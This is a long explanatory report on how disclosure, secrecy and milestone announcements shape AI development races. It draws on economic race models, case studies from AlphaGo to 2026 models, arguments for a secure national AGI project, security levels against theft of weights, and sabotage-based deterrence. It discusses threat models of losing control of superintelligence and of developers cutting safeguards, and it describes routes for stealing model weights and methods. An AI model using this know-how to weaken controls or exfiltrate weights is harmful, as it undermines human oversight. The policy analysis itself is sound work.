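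A developer might announce a milestone to discourage its competitors. Ding cites two models from 2026 that examine this. Kocourek and Kováč work out when revealing a breakthrough persuades a rival to abandon its research. Shao and colleagues study milestones that show both that a goal is feasible, which encourages a rival, and that the leader is further ahead, which discourages it. In their model, firms disclose when the discouragement is stronger.

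### Which kinds of openness tighten a race

So far, "information" has meant knowledge of how capable the competitors are. A developer can also publish its methods, safety techniques or plans. In his 2017 paper, Bostrom considered how publishing each would affect a race, using argument rather than equations.

| What a developer shares | Effect on the race | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific results and source code | Tightens it by giving rivals the same algorithms | Makes it harder for a small group to monopolise AI, or for a government to take AI development over |
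| Capabilities and forecasts | Uncertain, and possibly tightens it | Helps society prepare and shows a government when to step in |
| Safety techniques | Little, if they reveal nothing else | Lets outsiders find mistakes and improve the methods |
| Goals and plans for governing the AI | Eases it if rivals expect to share the benefits | Builds trust and favours projects with widely attractive goals |

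A tighter race gives the front-runner less time to install controls. It may also rule out control methods that make the AI less effective. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can accept the slower speed. When many developers are near the front, at least one will probably go ahead without safeguards, and it is harder for them all to agree.

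Bostrom's doubt about disclosing capabilities rests partly on a model he had developed with Armstrong and Shulman. In a note, he calls it "one simple model" in which transparency about capabilities makes the race worse even if it reveals nothing about how to build AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues later showed that this result holds only if the race is decisive, which weakens that reason for keeping capabilities secret. Their work does not affect his argument about source code, which concerns what rivals can do rather than what they know about one another.

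Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" as long as it did not spill over into other secrets. But Stafford and colleagues argue that a state that has been avoiding the riskiest version of a technology may start using it once someone makes it somewhat safer, just as a driver with better brakes may go faster. In their model, this response can cancel the benefit of the safety improvement or even raise the overall risk, until the technology is safe enough that further improvements always help. The problem is greatest in their model when enmity is low, because fierce enemies would already be using the risky version.

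Bostrom also considered timing. If advanced AI is far off, research published today will have spread by the final stage anyway, so a project might publish early and keep its work secret later. Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend a similar sequence for capabilities. But openness can also reassure rivals that they will share in the results, and a developer that is free to stop sharing later cannot offer that assurance.

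### When rivals can respond to each other

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each competitor chooses its safety level once. Several economists published models in 2026 in which firms watch each other and adjust. Secrecy does harm in these models in a way the earlier ones could not represent.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at its own steady rate. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good. The firms are "pacing" when they advance no faster than safety research.

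Whether the firms can sustain joint pacing depends on the risk of disaster compared with the profits from moving faster. If the risk is low enough, each firm gains by racing whatever the other does, and no degree of transparency can sustain joint pacing. This formalizes the view that announcements change little because rivals are already racing. If the risk is high enough, the firms can pace each other even when they cannot see inside each other's laboratories.

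Between those levels, firms can sustain pacing by each threatening to race forever if it catches the other cheating. The threat works only if detection is quick. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's internal models become visible only when it deploys them, after a fixed delay. If safety research moves at half of full speed and the delay is a year, a cheating firm gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rival can react. If the delay is too long, cheating becomes worthwhile and pacing collapses. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an evaluator such as METR work inside the company.

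Fudenberg and Koh's firms need information about each other to check that a rival is keeping its side of a bargain. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can't use information this way because they have no later chance to respond. They use it only to decide how much safety to give up. To check a bargain, firms need believable information about current development, which a laboratory that publicises its successes when it chooses would not provide.

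An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), shows that better monitoring does not always help. It studies firms whose only decision is when to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The paper then supposes that each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. At intermediate levels of trust, quicker detection can at first make an early stop less likely, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop first. Even quicker detection makes early stopping possible again.

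Two other 2026 models focus more on why actors race than on information. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses the same kind of logistic contest as Emery-Xu and colleagues to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that if the market is large enough, firms will race even when achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In their model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they also make AGI more dangerous depends on the size of the market.

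### What the models leave out

These models mostly treat information as accurate. When capabilities are public in Armstrong's or Emery-Xu's race, every competitor knows the true figures and believes them. But Khrushchev's boasts about missiles were false, and Beria suspected that true reports about the bomb were forgeries. A developer may be able to bluff instead of staying silent or telling the truth, and a rival that expects bluffing may ignore a true announcement.

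Spying creates situations between the private-information and public-information cases, both of which give all competitors the same access to information. In 1945 Stalin knew a great deal about the American bomb, while Groves knew little about the Soviet project and did not realise how much Stalin knew. Spies also stole methods, which made the Soviet project more capable. The two main race models hold each competitor's capability fixed, so they cannot show what a laboratory loses when someone copies its algorithms or weights.

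Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits spying, voluntary disclosure, and agreements in which each side's behaviour depends on the other's. Bohr proposed telling Stalin about the bomb in order to open negotiations, and a model in which states cannot negotiate would include only the drawbacks of telling him. Fudenberg and Koh add mutual restraint, though the firms in their model reach it by watching each other rather than by talking.

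Real developers also make many announcements, so rivals learn over time whether a laboratory exaggerates, and they may draw conclusions from its silence. The laboratory in Ding's model chooses whether to make an announcement only once. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing is likely to make developers more secretive, an effect that most of these models leave out because they fix what each side knows before the race begins.

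The models' most important omission for predicting the effect of announcements is that total effort can change. The teams in Armstrong's model cannot hire people or buy computers, so news about a rival can change only how careful they are. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend fixed budgets by arguing that such races are usually too short for a state to greatly increase its military spending. Neither model allows for Stalin's main response to Hiroshima, which was to expand the Soviet bomb project enormously.

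## 2016 to 2026: What rivals did after AI milestones were announced

Several times since 2016, an AI developer has announced a milestone and a rival has then increased its spending or changed what it was working on. It is harder to tell whether the announcement caused the change.

News of a milestone can affect a rival in three ways. In a *possibility effect*, the rival learns that something can be done and starts work it had thought hopeless or a waste of money. In a *method effect*, it picks up hints about how to do it and saves some research. In an *alarm effect*, the news frightens politicians, directors or investors into paying for work that engineers already wanted to do. Stalin's response to Hiroshima was largely an alarm effect, since his physicists had known for years that a bomb was feasible.

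The cases below are only rough natural experiments, because nobody can observe the same race without the announcement. They also include no milestones that developers kept secret, which would be needed for comparison. The most useful checks are what the rival was doing before the news and whether its response came too soon for the news to have caused it.

### AlphaGo and China's plan of 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind to play the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. In May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion, Ke Jie. DeepMind had already described its methods in *Nature*, so it disclosed both what the program could do and how it worked.

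China's State Council issued a national AI plan on 20 July 2017 (translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). The plan aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth a trillion yuan, then about $150 billion. An article carried by CNAS (2017), an American think tank, called the AlphaGo matches China's "Sputnik moment" and cited two professors who advised the Chinese government as saying that the matches had spurred politicians to invest.

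The investor Kai-Fu Lee points out that the plan appeared less than two months after Ke Jie's last game. That is too little time for experts from across the Chinese bureaucracy to draft a national strategy. The match against Lee Sedol, sixteen months before the plan, is a more plausible cause. But four Chinese agencies published a three-year AI plan as early as May 2016, and New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) notes that China's technology companies had invested heavily well before the government set any targets. According to DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), almost every mid-sized technology company in China seemed to want to show off a self-driving car project by the summer of 2017.

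Lee also writes that Chinese venture capitalists responded to the plan by supplying 48% of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017, overtaking the United States for the first time. The plan came out more than halfway through that year, so it can't have prompted all of the funding.

DigiChina's translators disagreed in *AI Policy and China* about what the plan meant. One read it as a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot", and another as a bureaucratic manoeuvre by its authors. An alarm effect is possible under either reading, because officials who already wanted an AI programme could have used AlphaGo to argue for one. There is less sign of a method effect, since the plan covered a whole industry and little of it depended on methods for playing Go.

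### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It published a paper on its methods and released the weights of a small version with 124 million parameters, but held back the larger versions for fear that people would use them for fake news and impersonation. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model of 1.5 billion parameters in November.

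By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had released a full-sized copy. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, had promised in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* to publish his copy on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He changed his mind after talking to researchers.

Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 that August. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated that training took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided. The students had no experience of language modelling. They adapted the code of Grover, a fake-news generator whose makers had also released it cautiously, and they had to guess how OpenAI had cleaned its training data.

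The people who copied GPT-2 did so partly because OpenAI had withheld it. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), they wanted to show that a malicious person could easily do the same, which would make partial publication futile. Solaiman and colleagues came to agree that secrecy could not protect a model once OpenAI had described it and released a smaller version. They also found that press coverage of GPT-2's dangers had prompted people to discuss misusing it online, though the discussion had faded by May and those involved showed little technical skill.

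The episode is mainly evidence of a method effect, because OpenAI had published most of the method. Withholding the weights still kept a full-sized copy out of public hands for six months. The announcement also led Hugging Face and the team behind Grover to adopt staged release, so a disclosure can make other developers more careful as well as less careful.

### GPT-3, ChatGPT and Google

In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, a model over a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* traces how similar models spread to other developers. It concludes that publicity about GPT-3's capabilities sped rivals up more than anything else, and that lack of computing power held them back most.

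Google and its sister laboratory DeepMind had the compute, engineers and data to build a model like GPT-3, but they seem to have lacked the insight that such models were so useful and improved so predictably with size. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's announcement. The first successful replication of GPT-3 took two years and came from Meta, which spent about $1.7 million on the final training run, compared with an estimated $12 million for OpenAI.

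Rethink Priorities also estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on scaling, another developer would have taken about six more months to reach the same point, with a 90% range of one to eighteen months. This is a researcher's judgement, but it fits what people at DeepMind remember. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher there, said that colleagues had already begun to scale up language models and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Excitement about GPT-3 surged some time after the paper came out, when outsiders posted demonstrations on Twitter, so a capability that people can try may do more to spur rivals to act than a technical report.

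Google learned from ChatGPT that the public wanted a chatbot, but it learned very little about what was technically possible. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google already had a larger language model, PaLM, and had been testing chatbots for more than a year. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within two months, and in January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI.

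Google's managers declared a "code red" in December 2022. The company announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, merged its two main AI laboratories in April, and released the first Gemini models in December. Capital spending at Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose only slightly, from about $31 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2023, then jumped to $53 billion in 2024. Google seems to have responded first by redirecting its existing resources, and only later by greatly increasing its spending.

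This case also provides direct evidence of a company relaxing its precautions after a competitor's success. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to speed up its reviews of whether products were fair and to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept in releasing them. Those reviews dealt with bias and reputation rather than loss of control, and Google was defending its search business against Microsoft, so it would have faced this pressure without any talk of AGI.

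### From o1 to DeepSeek's R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely known reasoning model, which was trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI hid most of the method, including the model's full train of thought. But it said that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, and it published graphs showing that scores rose with more training and more time to think. Competitors could tell from this roughly which approach to investigate.

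The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, along with the model's weights and a paper explaining how it was trained. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, notes that several developers followed o1 within months. It suggests a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough convinces others that they can match it, so they put effort into copying it. Epoch estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much training compute as o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

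DeepSeek had already published GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power, in February 2024, seven months before o1. It used GRPO to improve a model's mathematics and later to train R1, so it might have reached a reasoning model anyway. Most likely, o1 helped persuade DeepSeek to invest heavily in an approach it was already exploring, which would combine a possibility effect with a weak method effect. Epoch gives a clearer example in AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small team of academics nearly reproduced it within seven months, despite limited public information.

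### The American reaction to R1

DeepSeek disclosed R1's capability, method and weights together, and the release caused more alarm in the United States than o1 had caused in China. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) says the model surprised the world by being efficient and close to the frontier. Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) puts the fall in American technology stocks at $1 trillion. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call.

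Investors sold because they thought cheap models might reduce demand for chips, so the alarm at first took money away from the American AI industry. The companies went on spending, but their enormous budgets for 2025 are weak evidence that they were responding to DeepSeek. On 3 January, before R1 came out, Microsoft announced a plan to spend $80 billion on AI data centres. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a data-centre project of up to $500 billion, one day after R1, so they must already have been planning it for some time.

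R1 had a clearer influence on what developers released. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring some releases forward. He also said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" in keeping its models closed. In August 2025 the company released the weights of two models, its first open language models since GPT-2. Epoch AI reports that several companies in China began releasing weights after R1, and Baidu cited DeepSeek when it gave up its commitment to closed models. These firms copied DeepSeek's commercial strategy, which required no additional chips.

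### Mythos and Kimi K3 in 2026

Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into software, alarmed people who could not use it. Anthropic restricted access, and in June 2026 US export controls made the model unavailable to everyone outside the United States. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that China promoted open AI to the world while privately fearing this closed model. *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) describes security companies and elite state universities building systems of AI agents and training specialists for both attack and defence.

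Competitors also made their own announcements. About two weeks after the export controls, a Chinese company and Japan's Sakana AI launched cybersecurity models that they claimed matched Anthropic's, according to *Chinese and Japanese companies launch AI models* (2026). A frontier model takes longer than two weeks to build, so both companies must have been working on theirs already. The controls gave them a reason to launch, since foreign customers had just lost access to the American product. Their claims deserve some doubt, because Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, found in October that the best open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download, were still six to seven months behind the best closed ones on cybersecurity.

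In July, the alarm was on the American side, after the Beijing start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that on Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. In *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, Shen (2026) quotes analysts who thought K3 could narrow the American lead to weeks.

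American developers pulled further ahead that autumn. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this score as above the earlier trend. Moonshot's K3 is a weak explanation for the gain, because Anthropic and OpenAI had shared first place in October, with Google close behind, so each had a nearer competitor than Moonshot. The fastest American reaction of the year was to other Americans, when OpenAI set its agents to work on the Millennium Prize problems after hearing that someone else had solved two.

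Moonshot also kept going. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that its next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, took 93 days to reach the level of an American closed model but remained 11 to 12 points behind the best ones on another index. In Liu's *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (2026), published by the state-run Global Times, Chinese experts credited their country's progress to years of sustained investment. State media have a reason to prefer that account to one in which China reacts to America, but it is also consistent with what Chinese companies were doing before both AlphaGo and o1.

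### Whether rivals are already at full speed

If rivals are already going as fast as they can, an announcement should not change their rate of progress. The American trend fits this quite well. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. The shock of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 did not visibly change the rate of progress, whereas the invention of reasoning models did. But progress might have slowed in 2025 if R1 had not alarmed anyone, and the index covers only models that outsiders can test.

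Estimates of how far China lags behind vary with what is being compared.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models against the American frontier since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models from any country against closed ones since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, reported by NDTV | Leading Chinese open-weight models against closed frontier models in 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
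| Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* | Chinese models against their competitors in November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

Caixin Global (2026) cites a different measure, the gap in scores between the top American and Chinese models, which Stanford University's AI Index puts at only 2.7%. This does not contradict the other measures, because a small difference in scores can still take months to close.

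Chinese developers' lag behind American ones has varied, but they have neither caught up nor dropped out. Both sides may be working as fast as they can. Chinese developers may instead be waiting for Americans to show what works and then copying it, in which case their pace would depend heavily on disclosure. Either explanation would produce much the same lag, so its size cannot show which is true.

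Some people inside the race believe it would go on regardless. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote in a widely shared post that he expected AI to match his programming skills within a year. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates his explanation that he kept working because other companies' models "would develop all the same" if he slacked off or sabotaged the work. He also compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. No single announcement produced that attitude, and silence from Anthropic probably wouldn't soften it.

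Some potential rivals, however, had not yet joined the race. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* (2026) describes three large Chinese companies from other parts of the technology industry that had begun developing their own language models. It compares this to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all starting to build models from scratch. Earlier successes may have drawn these companies in. An announcement that has no effect on the front-runners may still add competitors, which makes a race more dangerous in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model.

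### Short of chips, or short of will or direction

Whether a rival can respond to news depends on what limits its progress. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips, all busy, and cannot buy more. After a competitor's breakthrough, its directors triple the budget, but the work goes on much as before because the extra money can't be spent on chips. Now suppose the laboratory also learns from the news which of two approaches works. It moves 4,000 chips from the failing approach to the working one and makes faster progress with the same hardware.

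Chinese developers have much less compute than American ones. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Even a company that learned every secret of a new American model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader kept improving its own models. Export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy abroad, and Chinese factories cannot yet make up the difference. Chang (2026) reports in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* that Chinese developers have still kept building larger models, helped by lower costs and eager investors.

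The supply of chips also limits how much the whole industry can speed up at once. Bogaart and colleagues find that the new AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. This growth is very fast, but it is limited by factories and power stations that take years to build. In the short run, a laboratory that reacts to an announcement by ordering more chips mostly takes them from other buyers.

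News has a larger effect on a rival that has the means to build something but lacks the will or doesn't know what to build. DeepMind and Google could afford to build a GPT-3 in 2020 but did not yet see why they should. Google had the technology for a chatbot in 2022 but was reluctant to release it. Even laboratories that are short of chips have some freedom to change direction, because most of their compute goes to experiments, according to Epoch, and they can choose different ones. So while it is fair to say that the leading developers are working at "full speed", they may not be working on the right thing.

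Given enough time, an alarmed government can also ease a shortage of chips by paying for factories, tolerating smuggling or renting computers abroad. Stalin similarly made up for a lack of uranium by sending huge numbers of people to look for it. Epoch thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years but is less sure about the longer run, and it sees signs of a stronger push towards AGI in China's latest five-year plan. An announcement made today might therefore have its largest effect on a rival several years later, when it would be almost impossible to trace that effect to the announcement.

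For now, Chinese developers may gain more from American models than from American announcements. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that this could cut the compute needed to approach the frontier several-fold, but not tenfold. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's home-grown capabilities from those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and similar routes. They want to know how the gap would change if American companies slowed down to spend more time on safety. If much of the Chinese pace comes from American models, it would slow as well. A laboratory worried about such a rival would then gain more from restricting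 access to its models than from keeping quiet about what they can do.

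## 2024 to 2026: The case for a closed national project, and how rivals might answer

A laboratory can restrict who uses its models, which keeps rivals from training on their answers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that American AI needed much stronger protection and that only the government could provide it. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on the approach of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. In the chapter *The Project*, he forecast that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily and a few hundred of their researchers to move to a secure site.

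Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, backed the idea. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. The commission's twelve members approved the report unanimously. They asked Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI and data-centre companies. They also wanted AI equipment to have a "DX" rating, which moves an order to the front of the queue for defence supplies.

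Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the programme, said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the United States had to be the "first mover". When the interviewer asked about humans losing control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government, which did not address whether anyone could control it. He added that the country would have to confront the risks along the way.

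### What a national project would hide

The commission's recommendation does not mention secrecy. Aschenbrenner argues for secrecy to protect methods and weights, but he does not want to hide the project from legislators. In a footnote to *The Project*, he writes that Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, which is true of nearly all its members, and that the country probably shouldn't repeat this. He suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials.

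Other governments would learn of such a project in any case. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and the largest group of data centres to need 100 gigawatts. China would also learn of a race to AGI from any law that funded it. In 1950 Truman's statement that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb was enough to make Stalin sign decrees for a Soviet one within a month.

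### How a lead could pay for safety

Aschenbrenner argues in another chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, that America's lead depends heavily on algorithmic secrets, the discoveries that let a developer get more out of the same computers. He expected these secrets to become worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more chips. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reports that the compute a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a tenfold advantage equals a little over two years of progress.

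Aschenbrenner thinks model weights will matter more once a model can do AI research by itself. A rival that stole such a model could immediately use it to develop a successor, even if the rival had been far behind before the theft.

He argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* that a country well ahead can give up part of its lead for safety, perhaps by delaying for six months at a critical stage, or by moving much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safer. He thinks this would be possible with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one. Bostrom had made much the same point in 2017.

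Aschenbrenner adds that private companies would struggle to use the lead to pause, because one that paused alone would lose to its American competitors. A merged project would remove that problem. OpenAI's rush to solve the Millennium Prize problems in 2026 supports him on this point, since it was a response to a rumour about other Americans.

To see what a theft would do, suppose an American project is 12 months ahead of a Chinese one and both normally advance at the same speed. The Americans stop improving their system for six months while they work out how to control it. Without a theft, the Chinese close half the gap and the Americans resume with a six-month lead.

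Now suppose a spy copies the weights at month three. The lead has already shrunk to nine months, and it disappears once the Chinese have the stolen system running. The Americans have done half their safety work. If they finish it, they will be three months behind when they resume, and if they abandon it, they will be level with China but using a system they know they have not finished testing.

Stolen methods take longer to use, because the thief still has to train a model. If training takes three months, the Chinese catch up just as the Americans finish their safety work.

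| Event at month three | American position at month three | American position at month six, if the safety work continues |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 9 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
| Theft of methods, followed by three months of training | 9 months ahead | Level |
| Theft of weights | Level | 3 months behind |
| Theft of weights, after which a chip shortage halves Chinese progress | Level | 1.5 months behind |

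The example assumes that the Americans would pause, but a lead only makes a pause possible. In 1944 the United States had good evidence that Germany was not competing seriously, but it kept building the bomb at full speed. Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government project would handle such choices well, but he thinks start-ups under commercial pressure would handle them worse.

He also supports his argument with an overstated claim from atomic history, that Fermi's silence about graphite doomed the German project by sending it down a wrong path. Germany never made the industrial effort that a bomb required, and a correct measurement of graphite would not have changed that.

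### Keeping secrets from a determined state

Developers can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but not methods, which exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. The most valuable methods may also be the easiest to leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The idea is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

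They consulted 20 experts, identified 44 ways to steal methods, and described five levels of protection. Each level includes the measures below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intruders |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Encrypted devices; sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
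| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Formal compartments; monitoring of staff behaviour; no personal devices |
| 4 | Leading intelligence agencies on ordinary operations | Disconnected networks; limits on foreign travel; reporting of relationships |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top-priority operations | Vetted staff in isolated buildings; no remote work; on-site living quarters |

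Even the fifth level requires only a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" such operations, and a single successful theft might be enough.

In 2024, companies were far from this level of security. Aschenbrenner wrote that Google DeepMind rated its own protection of weights at level 0, on a scale where level 4 gave a developer some chance against the most capable states. According to a US indictment he quotes, a Google employee took AI files by pasting them into a notes application and converting the notes to PDFs. A security expert told him that even after a crash programme by private companies, China could probably steal the weights if it made this its top priority, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10%. This estimate comes from one unnamed person, but it is the main reason Aschenbrenner gives for involving the government.

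A government project would have its own weaknesses. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that data centres built from existing components could contain hidden Chinese back doors, and that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. Taiwanese factories make most of the chips.

Spies also got into the Manhattan Project, despite Groves's guards and compartmentalization. Ord concluded from this that key ideas about AI would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos (Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). Rivals would stay close behind, leaving very little time for safety work at the end. Ord therefore objects to plans that postpone safety work until powerful AI is almost ready. His objection applies to Aschenbrenner's plan if the Americans count on a long pause that a leak could cut short.

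Aschenbrenner warned in June 2024 that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, and he named reinforcement learning as one area where laboratories were looking for them. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1 within about four months. China did acquire the method quickly, but not obviously by theft, since DeepSeek was already working on reinforcement learning. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept of reasoning models as one that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer.

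OpenAI also suggested that DeepSeek had used distillation, training its own model on the outputs of o1, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Guards and vetting would not have stopped a competitor from learning from a model on public sale, so a national project that wanted to close this route would have to keep its best models away from customers. In the same article, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's earlier study of how to protect model weights, says nobody has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers cannot extract its secrets.

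Stolen methods are also less useful to a thief who is short of chips. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research. Chinese developers were still several months behind American ones in 2026, so either they were stealing much less than Andreessen thought or they lacked the chips to use what they stole.

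### The cost in talent and speed

Aschenbrenner accepts that security would slow American laboratories, perhaps by 10%. He argues that it is better to keep 90% of the country's speed as an advantage than to let China steal everything. In the 12-month example, a developer that works at 90% speed loses about 1.2 months of its lead each year, while one whose weights are stolen at month three loses nine months. Judged only by its effect on the lead, a year of security is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a theft by more than about 13 percentage points.

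If security halves the developer's speed, however, the developer loses six months a year, and the measures have to cut the chance of theft by 67 percentage points. The size of the slowdown therefore matters a great deal, but nobody has measured it for the highest levels of protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security levels 4 and 5 to change how an organisation operates. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most secret compartments, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Szilard complained that the same rule had delayed the atomic bomb by eighteen months.

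Nevo thinks people exaggerate the disruption. Most staff at a laboratory do not need to read the full weights of its best model, so only small groups would have to work under the strictest rules. This is a good answer for weights but less convincing for methods, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, Nevo among them, find that protecting methods requires broader restrictions on daily work. Aschenbrenner expects only dozens of people to need the details of any one breakthrough, and he points to trading firms that keep their strategies secret even though an employee could give one away in an hour's conversation. But those firms mostly have to worry about competitors rather than foreign intelligence services.

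Recruitment may be a bigger problem. By one count in the AI Frontiers article, nearly half of the top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, and a standard government background check can take months or years. The Manhattan Project also relied on refugees and foreigners, but they had few other places to do the work, while today's engineers have many. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, predicted that if the government told the best engineers to live in rural North Dakota, they would join a start-up instead.

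*Implications of the AI Security Gap* points out that strict security would also slow the safety research that a lead is supposed to allow time for. If security cut the speed of that research by a third, six months of safety work would take nine. A project with a twelve-month lead would then have only three months of it left, even if it kept its secrets.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival that cannot steal an AI system may still be able to sabotage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a theory of deterrence on this possibility. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their theory, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

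AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that builds superintelligence will either control it and be able to threaten its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals are worse off either way, so they have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, for example with cyberattacks. A state that expects sabotage may decide not to try to build superintelligence.

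Aschenbrenner foresees the same danger. He writes that each side will have a strong incentive to disable the other's computers before falling permanently behind. He proposes that the United States build a large enough lead that China knows it cannot win, and then offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, and China would accept limits on its own AI.

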